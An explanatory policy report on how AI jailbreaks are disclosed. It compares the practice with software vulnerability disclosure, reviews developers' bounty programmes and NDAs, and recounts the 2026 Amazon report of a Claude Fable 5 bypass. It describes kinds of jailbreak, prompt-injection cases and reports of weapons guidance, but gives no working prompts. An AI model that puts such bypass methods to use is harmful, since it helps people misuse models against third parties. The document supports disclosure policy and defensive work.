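# How AI Companies Disclose, Delay and Name Jailbreaks of Each Other's Models

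## Jailbreaks and the disclosure rules of software security

A jailbreak is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model past its safeguards against harmful use. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening requests and answers with smaller AI systems called classifiers, restricting who has access, and monitoring use. The safeguards usually work, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspects that no company can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak.

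Hobbyists, academics, government testers, paid contractors and staff at rival AI companies all look for jailbreaks. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released that same week. The finder is the person or organisation that discovers a jailbreak, and the developer is the company that makes the affected model and can change its safeguards. The finder must decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet and how much to publish, from a short notice to the working prompts.

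AI companies have few agreed rules for disclosing jailbreaks of each other's models. Software security has had disclosure rules for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, who specialize in security, law and machine learning, judged that reporting of AI flaws lags "far behind" that of software flaws.

### Narrow, universal and transferable jailbreaks

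Jailbreaks differ in how many forbidden requests they work for and how many models they work on. Suppose a company named Alder sells a chatbot for libraries and trains it never to reveal the ending of a story. A reader finds an opening sentence that gets the chatbot to name the murderer in one detective novel, but does nothing else. That jailbreak is narrow. If the sentence also gets the chatbot to reveal the ending of any other novel, film or play, and the crossword solutions it withholds, the jailbreak is universal, meaning it works across a wide range of forbidden requests on one model. If the sentence also works on a chatbot from Birch, an unrelated company with the same rule against spoilers, the jailbreak is transferable. A jailbreak can be transferable but narrow if it reveals the ending of only one novel on both chatbots, or universal but not transferable if it reveals everything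 Alder's chatbot withholds and fails on Birch's.

Testers differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. In an experiment described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets a test that is looser in requiring only that the same added text work on many different requests, but broader in that those requests may span unrelated fields. Writers also confuse "universal" with "transferable". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal" for flaws that affect many companies' systems at once, which is what "transferable" means.

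The minimum that counts as a jailbreak is also disputed. When an AI researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not one, because the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal and had not affected the separate classifiers that guard against the gravest misuse. This distinction matters for judging danger, but it is awkward as a definition, because Anthropic itself lists the model's safety training among its safeguards, and talking a model out of a refusal defeats that training. It seems better to count such cases as jailbreaks and grade them as minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also treats "bypass" as a synonym for "jailbreak".

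### How software security came to coordinated disclosure

In the early years of networked computing, someone who found a security flaw in a program quietly told the vendor, the company that made it. In late 1988 a self-replicating program spread through many research and defence computers, and that December DARPA (1988), the US military's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. Its Coordination Center, CERT/CC, is still based at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. CERT/CC became the first well-known coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between vendors and the people who find flaws. It checked each report, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix existed.

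According to *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), that last condition gave vendors no reason to hurry, since nothing would be published until they had a fix. Some vendors threatened people who wanted to publish the flaws they had found, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

Impatience with this produced the full disclosure movement, whose supporters published everything they knew immediately. Its main venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin opened on 5 November 1993. Goerzen and Coleman report in *From subversives to CEOs* that the first post in its archive discussed a recent CERT advisory, and that the first reply praised the post for giving the facts "without a bunch of legal noise". CERT also had defenders on the list. Vixie (1994) thought the hostility was misplaced, because CERT had done a good service if it reached the vendors before everybody knew of a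 bug. But in the usual course of events, as Vixie described it, attackers were often using a hole before anyone reported it, and some vendors then prepared a patch while others ignored the report.

Both camps wanted to shrink what Schneier called the "window of exposure", the area under a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw, again as word spreads, and steeply once somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. Advocates of secrecy hoped to shrink the window by keeping the knowledge from attackers, and advocates of full disclosure by forcing a faster patch.

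Full disclosure changed how vendors behaved, and Microsoft is the standard example. In 1997, when a developer released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, the company replied that the problem was "not a security flaw". Years of public embarrassment followed, and by 2002 Bill Gates was calling security the company's highest priority. According to an account that USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, published six years into the movement, the internet collapse that critics had predicted had not happened. But disclosure also did harm. Microsoft's Scott Culp, who called the practice "information anarchy" in 2001, could point to several worms that followed the publication of the flaws they used.

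The compromise took shape around the turn of the century, when CERT/CC announced that it would publish software flaws after a set period whether or not the vendor had fixed them. In ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, it explained that the public has an interest in knowing the risk and vendors have an interest in having enough time. Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, which often published working attack code immediately, told Government Technology that the change was a step in the right direction, but maintained that most vendors would not fix a hole until somebody demonstrated it.

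The result is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo, and people still disagree about how long it should last. It ends with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and points to the fix. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell. The finder keeps asking them until there are no more steps to take or people to inform.

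In a later essay, Schneier argued that private warnings work only because the finder can threaten to publish. Without that threat, vendors had ignored private reports for years. If he is right, a developer that obtains a finder's permanent silence removes the threat that makes companies act.

### One software bug from report to payment

In an ordinary case of software disclosure, the flaw might be in booking software that hotels install on their own servers. A guest who changes one digit in the web address of a reservation can see a stranger's name, address and passport number. One guest, a security researcher, discovers this and decides to report it.

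The report has to reach somebody who can act on it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* advises every organisation to keep a dedicated email address or web form for this purpose. The researcher writes down the steps, an engineer at the vendor follows them and sees the stranger's reservation, and the two agree on an embargo. If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can take the report to CERT/CC. If the fault is in a component that other booking programs also use, the case becomes a multi-party disclosure, in which several affected vendors receive the same report at once and work under one embargo.

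Next the bug gets a CVE identifier (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public serial number for one software vulnerability, made up of a year and a figure, as in CVE-2026-109618. It lets the vendor, the hotels, the makers of scanning tools and the press be sure they mean the same flaw. Two employees of MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, proposed the list in January 1999, and according to the CVE Program's *History* it opened that September with 321 entries. Rijo (2026), in *CVE*, put the total at over 300,000. By October 2024 more than 400 organisations in 40 countries could assign the numbers, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. The surge in records is straining the system, and Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, described a US government plan to raise their quality.

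The vulnerability is then scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can use the flaw over the internet, whether it takes special conditions, an account or a victim's help, and how badly it damages the secrecy, integrity or availability of data. A formula turns the answers into a number. Under version 3.1, the hotel bug scores 7.5, or "high", because it works remotely, needs no account and exposes private data without altering anything. If the attacker first needed an ordinary guest account, the score would drop to 6.5, or "medium". People disagree about the answers, but they all use the same questions. AI companies have only begun to draft an equivalent, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which Anthropic published in July 2026 and which runs from 0 to 4.

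The vendor writes a patch, and when the engineer repeats the researcher's steps, the stranger's reservation no longer appears. The vendor releases the patch on the agreed day, with an advisory giving the CVE identifier and the score. Hotels still have to install the patch, and some will take months.

A vendor that runs a bug bounty programme also pays the researcher for a report that meets its rules, usually more for a more serious flaw. Many vendors run these programmes through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The rules commonly include a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue finders who test and report in good faith. Finders have long feared legal action. Schneier recalled that Niels Ferguson, who had found a flaw in an Intel video encryption system, withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, while Intel dismissed the flaw as "theoretical".

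### Where the comparison strains

The hotel bug is a coding mistake. Somebody forgot to check whose reservation the guest was asking for, and an engineer can find the line and correct it. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a particular line. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that machine learning models in general are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their flaws are harder to pin down even when they are easy to exploit. Most of the practical difficulties follow from this.

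The engineer's first task is to reproduce the report. The hotel bug works every time, but a language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same input may draw a refusal in one attempt and a full answer in the next. "Reproduced" therefore means little without a success rate. If a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts, a developer that tries it three times will see only refusals about 86% of the time, and may close the report in good faith. An attacker can keep trying. With a success rate of *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 64% for twenty attempts at 5%. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, accordingly recommend that a report state how often the bad output appears. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they also need to know the model's version and how the finder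 accessed it, because one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products.

Jailbreak fixes are also measured by their success rate. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result for a jailbreak, but it differs in kind from the hotel patch, after which the attack never works. If 1% of attempts still got through, a hundred independent tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure overstates the danger, since what gets through is, in Anthropic's view, not detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitoring may catch someone who tries a hundred times. Still, nobody can close a jailbreak report as conclusively as software engineers are used to closing bug reports.

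Fixing a jailbreak can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin", and it acknowledged that the new classifier flags more innocent coding and debugging work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same choice by Anthropic, which knowingly accepted that biologists with ordinary questions would be diverted to a less capable model. Software patches sometimes break things as well, but a vendor rarely has a principled reason to leave a known vulnerability open. A model developer may have one if the jailbreak is minor and closing it would block thousands of honest requests. But a developer that merely wants to avoid the work can give the same reason, and an outsider will find it hard to tell the difference.

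AI developers can distribute a fix more easily than the booking-software vendor can, because most leading models are hosted on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users reach them over the internet. CERT/CC says that online services in general can often deliver a fix to most customers quickly, whereas some household devices need physical replacement. Anthropic could put its new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user without asking anyone to install anything. It had already suspended the model for all users at once after a US government order on 12 June 2026.

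None of this holds for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the developer has released for download. The developer cannot reach the machines that hold the copies, and the people who have them can retrain them or run them without classifiers or monitoring. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, concluded that programmes for receiving reports now have to account for uncontrolled modified copies. An embargo makes sense when it gives the developer time to prepare a fix, but the developer cannot fix these copies.

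Publication also serves a different purpose for jailbreaks. When the hotel advisory appears, hotels can install the patch, or take the booking page offline until they have. Letting the people at risk protect themselves was always a large part of the case for telling the public. With a jailbreak, the person using the product is the one misusing it, and the possible victims are third parties who may never have heard of the model. They can do almost nothing in response to a public notice. Publishing can still put pressure on the developer and inform governments and researchers, so there is still a case for it, but a narrower one. The risk may also come sooner. On Schneier's curve, risk rises fastest when somebody turns knowledge of a flaw into a tool, which can take skill and time. Some jailbreaks require both, because they need careful prompting and many retries, but for others the prompt is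 already the tool, and anyone can copy and paste it.

The last difficulty is working out who is affected. A software flaw that affects many companies usually does so because their products share a component. In December 2021 the Log4Shell flaw affected a huge range of products because they all contained the same free logging component, and each maker could search its own code for it. AI developers that share no code can be vulnerable to the same input, probably because they train on similar text with similar methods. CERT/CC faced an early form of this problem when it published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard technique of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. It asked whom to contact. The inventors of the technique had not deployed it in any product, and nobody had a list of the companies that had.

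Someone who finds a jailbreak has no component to search for either. They can only learn whether a second company's model is vulnerable by trying the jailbreak on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies. A researcher checking how far a jailbreak transfers may therefore need forgiveness from every company whose model they test, whereas the one who looked at a stranger's hotel reservation needed it from a single company.

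## Finding a developer channel that accepts jailbreak reports

The researcher who found the hotel bug could look up the vendor's address and expect someone there to treat a leaked passport number as a flaw, but someone who finds a jailbreak can't count on either. Some developers don't accept jailbreak reports. Others accept them only on certain subjects, or only from people who have promised not to discuss what they find.

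### What AI companies count as a flaw

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI in them. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample includes makers of apps and training tools as well as developers of large models. To see whether each company had a policy, they checked the main bug bounty platforms, search engines, the company's website and its security.txt, a small file that tells people where to report security flaws.

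Piao and colleagues found that 96 of the companies, or 36%, had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. The other 64% had one, whereas 72% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, run a bug bounty. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers counted even a bare contact address as a channel, and a bug bounty is a much bigger commitment.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues split the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them first sorted the same 100 units separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Flaws that broke an ordinary security goal, such as keeping data private, were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 90% for extracting a copy of a model and 71% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions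 in material that the model will read. Jailbreaking was in scope 27% of the time, and only hallucination, in which a model makes things up, was lower, at 17%. Since only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, 27% can mean at most about 13 companies.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both use text to get a model to do what it shouldn't. In prompt injection, the victim is a customer whose AI assistant obeys a stranger, and the company already knows how to protect customers. In a jailbreak, however, the customer is the attacker, and nobody's account or data is at risk. Piao and colleagues describe a school of thought in which the mechanism of a failure matters less than whether it violates a security goal. A security team that thinks this way will accept reports of prompt injection and reject reports of jailbreaks, because a jailbreak damages nothing that CVSS measures. This policy is consistent,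 but it means that someone who finds a jailbreak has nobody to tell unless another team accepts those reports.

Harmful output was in scope more often (45%) than jailbreaking, which is odd because a jailbreak is a way of producing harmful output. Some companies apparently accept reports of harmful output but not of the jailbreaks used to produce it.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies, mostly model developers, stated which AI reports they would accept. Another 115, typically makers of apps that generate text or images, had a policy that did not mention AI. The remaining 103 rejected AI reports or, much more often, had no reporting channel. A proactive company may still refuse jailbreak reports, since jailbreaking and hallucination were the exclusions that companies declared most often. Where the policy does not mention AI, a finder has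 to guess whether the company accepts jailbreak reports, and the app's maker may not be able to fix a model that it rents from another company.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most of the incidents concerned models' outputs, while companies and academics had focused on technical attacks. The database probably exaggerates this mismatch, because journalists and users submit many of its entries and are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen model. In general, companies clarified their policies only after academics had studied the problems and the public had encountered them.

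### Terms at the leading developers

The most detailed comparison of the largest developers' channels is by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, published in August 2026. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they know the channels first-hand but also have an interest in seeing them improved.

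They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To take part, a finder must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids sharing what the programme covers. Anthropic also runs an open programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. Their comparison leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

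| Developer and channel | Jailbreaks it covers | Who can report | Payment | Confidentiality | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CBRN bounty | CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Bounty | NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, CBRN bounty | CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Bounty | NDA covers all jailbreaks, fixed or not, unless Anthropic consents | Not clearly allowed |
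| Anthropic, cyber programme | Hacking, in Fable 5 only | Anyone | None | No NDA; finder agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic | Allowed |
| Google, buttons and forms in its products | No jailbreak programme; users can flag single answers | Any user | None | No agreement | No terms |
| Meta | Excluded | No route | None | No agreement | No terms |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), safety email address | Excluded from its bounty | Anyone | None | No agreement | No terms |

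Outside safety grades are little help to a finder deciding where to send a report. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has a panel of experts grade developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, even though Google, unlike the other two, has no jailbreak programme. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

Anthropic has more channels than the other developers, but the right one depends on what the jailbreak produces. Someone who gets Fable 5 to write ransomware can submit the jailbreak to the open cyber programme, which Anthropic runs on HackerOne. Someone who gets instructions for a nerve agent from Claude needs a place in the confidential bounty. A jailbreak that produces a recipe for an illegal drug falls under neither programme.

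The third finder does have somewhere to send a report. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a copy of Anthropic's 2024 announcement, gives an email address for other model safety concerns and says reports should include enough detail to replicate the problem. Anthropic also has a security.txt file that links to a general HackerOne form and a responsible disclosure policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the case a little when they say that no safe method exists outside the bounties. But they found that such reports often fail to reach the right team, and they had to contact staff they knew personally to get attention, which most finders can't do.

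The confidential bounties may also be closed when someone finds a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain about bounties that open for only one or two months and target particular products. In 2024, people had to apply for Anthropic's bounty by 16 August and wait until the autumn to hear whether they had a place. That schedule suits a company organizing a test, but it is little use to someone who finds a nerve agent jailbreak in September.

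A finder can also predict more easily how Anthropic will judge a cyber report, because Anthropic published, alongside the programme, a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and should not block. They should always block ransomware, spyware and the sabotage of power or water systems. For now they should also block work that security professionals do every day, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, because Anthropic can't yet tell trustworthy users from the rest. They should allow debugging, patching and questions about old vulnerabilities. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, does not count, since Anthropic publishes those itself. In the confidential bounties, by contrast, participants submit their work without seeing the rubric the developer will use to grade it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

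### Why Anthropic has two sets of rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about CBRN ones because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. After a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company badly needed to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks. The timing fits this explanation, since Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's plan for the HackerOne programme in its account of the government lifting those restrictions.

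If a jailbroken model finds a hole in a piece of software, the software's maker can patch it, and Anthropic argues that publishing such holes responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Nerve agents can't be patched, so a model's answer about them stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak. That is a good reason to keep the answer secret indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to forbid the finder to mention that the jailbreak existed.

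Anthropic accepts the case for disclosure elsewhere. In the rules of its general security bounty, it says it supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly. When its own staff find flaws in other people's software, Anthropic aims to follow industry disclosure norms and notify the maker as soon as possible.

The cyber programme leaves finders free to discuss their jailbreaks but doesn't pay them, while the paid bounty requires silence. Anthropic's 2024 bounty offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as CBRN. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that reasoning, the cyber programme gives honest finders somewhere to report jailbreaks but gives those motivated by money no reason to use it.

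### Safe harbour

A finder also needs to know whether a developer will punish the testing itself. Safe harbour clauses normally protect research that follows the policy they belong to. If that policy excludes jailbreaks, the clause may not protect someone who was looking for one. The testing also breaks the developer's usage policy, so reporting a jailbreak means admitting to a violation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers may not feel safe reporting at all.

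Promises of good treatment may also exclude some finders. The rules of Anthropic's general security bounty require finders to comply with every applicable law, and bar anyone who is on a sanctions list or lives in a country under US sanctions. Companies have legal reasons for these conditions, particularly when they pay finders. But a developer presumably wants to hear about a dangerous jailbreak wherever the finder lives, and it can accept a report without paying for it.

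### Google's case against jailbreak programmes

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programmes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company does not think such programmes are the right solution, because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products.

This has some merit, because a bug bounty works best when each report describes a separate flaw that an engineer can fix. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. A company that paid for each one could spend a great deal on variations of the same weakness, and its staff would have to sort through them all. It might do better to spend the money on training models to resist that whole class of jailbreaks.

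Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that fixes don't have to take long, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports this, since the company trained a classifier against the technique in the Amazon report within weeks. A developer may still need years to make a model that resists jailbreaks in general. But if a few examples are enough to block a class, they are worth having. Google's argument is a reason against paying for every jailbreak or promising to fix each one by a deadline, but not against accepting the examples.

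Google's product tools let a user report a single answer but not describe the method that produced it, which Google's engineers would need to know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. The user can also report an answer as unlawful, on a form where Google warns that it may take no action. Someone who had found a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could flag a hundred answers with these tools and have no way to tell Google that they all came from the same technique.

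### Confidentiality agreements

The main argument for an NDA is that a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. If the finder posts it on social media, anyone can use it in the meantime, including people looking for help with weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge this danger, citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Developers have a second reason to ask for secrecy when they give testers early access. Anthropic's 2024 bounty tested safeguards that it had not yet released, and in a later round it again asked for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly. Companies commonly ask for secrecy about unreleased products. A tester who published a new classifier's weaknesses before launch would help attackers prepare, and the developer might respond by testing with fewer outsiders.

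Both arguments justify temporary secrecy, but the agreements have no end date. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's covers everything from the prompts to the correspondence. A software embargo traditionally lasted a few months, and the finder could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. The NDAs remove the right to publish afterwards, and Schneier thought private reports depend on the threat of publication.

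NDAs can also keep a warning from people who need it. If a jailbreak also works on other developers' models, a finder who has signed one developer's NDA may not be free to tell the others. Governments, too, may hear only what the developer decides to tell them. The developer can pass on the warning, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Software companies have been moving in the same direction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a prominent critic, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asks why researchers would accept such terms in return for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", with no guarantee of payment. Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised similar objections to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. They pointed out that a participant whose report OpenAI rejects has no recourse but still can't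 talk about it. One, who said the subject interested them, wrote that an NDA "is a lot to ask". Comments like these suggest that the terms deter some capable testers, though they don't show how many.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow the nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). The full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but the finder could describe the work in general terms once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period had passed. The finder could also warn governments and other developers whose models were vulnerable. This seems clearly better than the current terms, because it protects nearly everything an attacker could use. The developer would mainly lose control over whether the public learns that its safeguards failed. A finder might still reveal too much in a general description, but an NDA can let the developer check the text for dangerous details without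 letting it veto publication.

### How reports fail

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then still called xAI. The company's bounty rules exclude problems with its models and direct finders to a safety email address, so Barton-Cooper wrote there. The email included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The email followed the company's instructions, and a report about mass-casualty weapons clearly deserved an answer, though one case can't show how the company treats reports in general.

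Well-connected finders get a reply more often, but it may disappoint them. Gleave's organisation works for many of the leading developers and has contacts at others. In its experience, they listen but dispute the severity of a finding, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Developers have a motive to grade jailbreaks as minor because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, while finders have a motive to grade them as serious because serious findings bring more money and attention. Because developers share no rubric for severity, one may put a report in its top category while another shows little interest in it.

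Developers and finders sometimes disagree about whether a flaw exists at all. Anthropic, for example, told SecurityWeek that the reported Fable 5 jailbreak was not one. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later case involving prompt injection, in which a researcher asked Anthropic's coding assistant to summarize a web page and the page got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts. Anthropic answered that the behaviour was "working as designed". A developer may have good reason to say this, for instance if it expects users to run the tool only where it can do little damage. But the answer also closes the report, and a finder who disagrees can then appeal only to the press.

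Fear of lawsuits may be another reason for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If someone used a jailbreak to cause harm, a detailed report of it that the company had acknowledged could be damaging evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their models. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after a public outcry.

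This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy. The finder keeps a copy of the email, the automated reply proves that it arrived, and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that answered and tried to fix the problem. An overworked team is a simpler explanation for most unanswered mail. Liability is a more plausible reason for not setting up a channel at all, because a company that never invites reports will receive fewer of them.

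When private channels fail, some people who find jailbreaks publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many would already rather post their jailbreaks on X than sign an NDA. They compare this to an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities, which they treat as a warning of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break promises to people who report in good faith.

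### The December 2026 complaint against Anthropic

The article *Anthropic* (2026), published on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr on 5 December, describes a security researcher's complaint about jailbreak reports that Anthropic had accepted. He had told the company about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and it had marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one again and found that Claude was vulnerable to exactly the same prompts. He says the company did not answer his reports.

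The article links to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), published there in July, described a set of jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models. David Kuszmar is very probably the researcher in question. The jailbreak he tried again, called "Inception", is older than the July piece and is one of two in the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). CERT/CC published that notice on 25 April 2025 and listed eight affected products, including Claude. If the complaint is accurate, a jailbreak still worked on Claude more than nineteen months after a public notice had named the product.

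Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public by 5 December. It may have fixed the jailbreak in the models it offered at the time, only for the weakness to return in a later one. It may have used "resolved" to mean that it had closed the ticket, or it may have judged the answers too minor to matter. The Greek article mentions recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on a uranium enrichment plant, but it is describing what seven jailbreaks obtained from several companies' models. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know which version of Claude the researcher tested and how often the prompts worked.

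The researcher used the same prompts, which is the most damaging detail for Anthropic. He argues that even the most basic blacklist would have caught them. A filter for exact wording gives little protection because an attacker can rephrase, so a developer might reasonably not bother with one. But a developer that calls a jailbreak resolved should at least have rerun the original prompts on each new model, which takes almost no effort. The public knows about this case only because the researcher was free to talk. A finder who had reported the same jailbreak through the confidential bounty would have needed Anthropic's consent to say it still worked.

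## When the finder is a competitor

An independent researcher who reports a jailbreak usually wants a fix, some credit or a payment. A competing developer may also benefit from its rival's failure. It employs skilled testers, and its chief executive can reach senior officials, so it can do far more with a jailbreak than a researcher whose report gets only an automated reply.

### What a company gains and risks by exposing a rival

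A bank choosing between two chatbots may reject the one whose safeguards have just failed in public, and the company that exposed the failure may win the sale. The finder also looks competent, and its own safeguards look better by comparison until somebody tests them. If the finding alarms officials, they may delay the rival's product or write rules that the finder already meets.

A rival whose model has been jailbroken can retaliate by testing the finder's models and publishing the results. It can also cut off the finder's access for breaking its usage policy. If the jailbreak also works on the finder's own models, the finder may embarrass itself too. The dispute can also involve a third company. Anthropic responded to Amazon's finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) by saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had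 the same level of capability.

Exposing a jailbreak of a rival's model can also damage trust in every developer, and a company that draws regulators' attention to a rival may come under scrutiny itself. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that the order against Anthropic could hurt the whole US industry, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that developers would become less open with the government about their models.

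### Fable 5 from release to return

Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the general public because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to twelve partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the flaws. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners and released Fable 5, which had more safeguards, to everyone.

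Anthropic did not present Fable 5 as immune to jailbreaks. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours before release. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS notes that, according to the model's documentation, the UK institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

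On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that the company's researchers had got past the safeguards. White House officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were Anthropic's competitors.

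Bessent, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials met on Friday 12 June to decide what to do. According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes, at about 1 pm Washington time, to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm. Issued under export-control powers, it barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump personally authorized the restriction.

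Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable.

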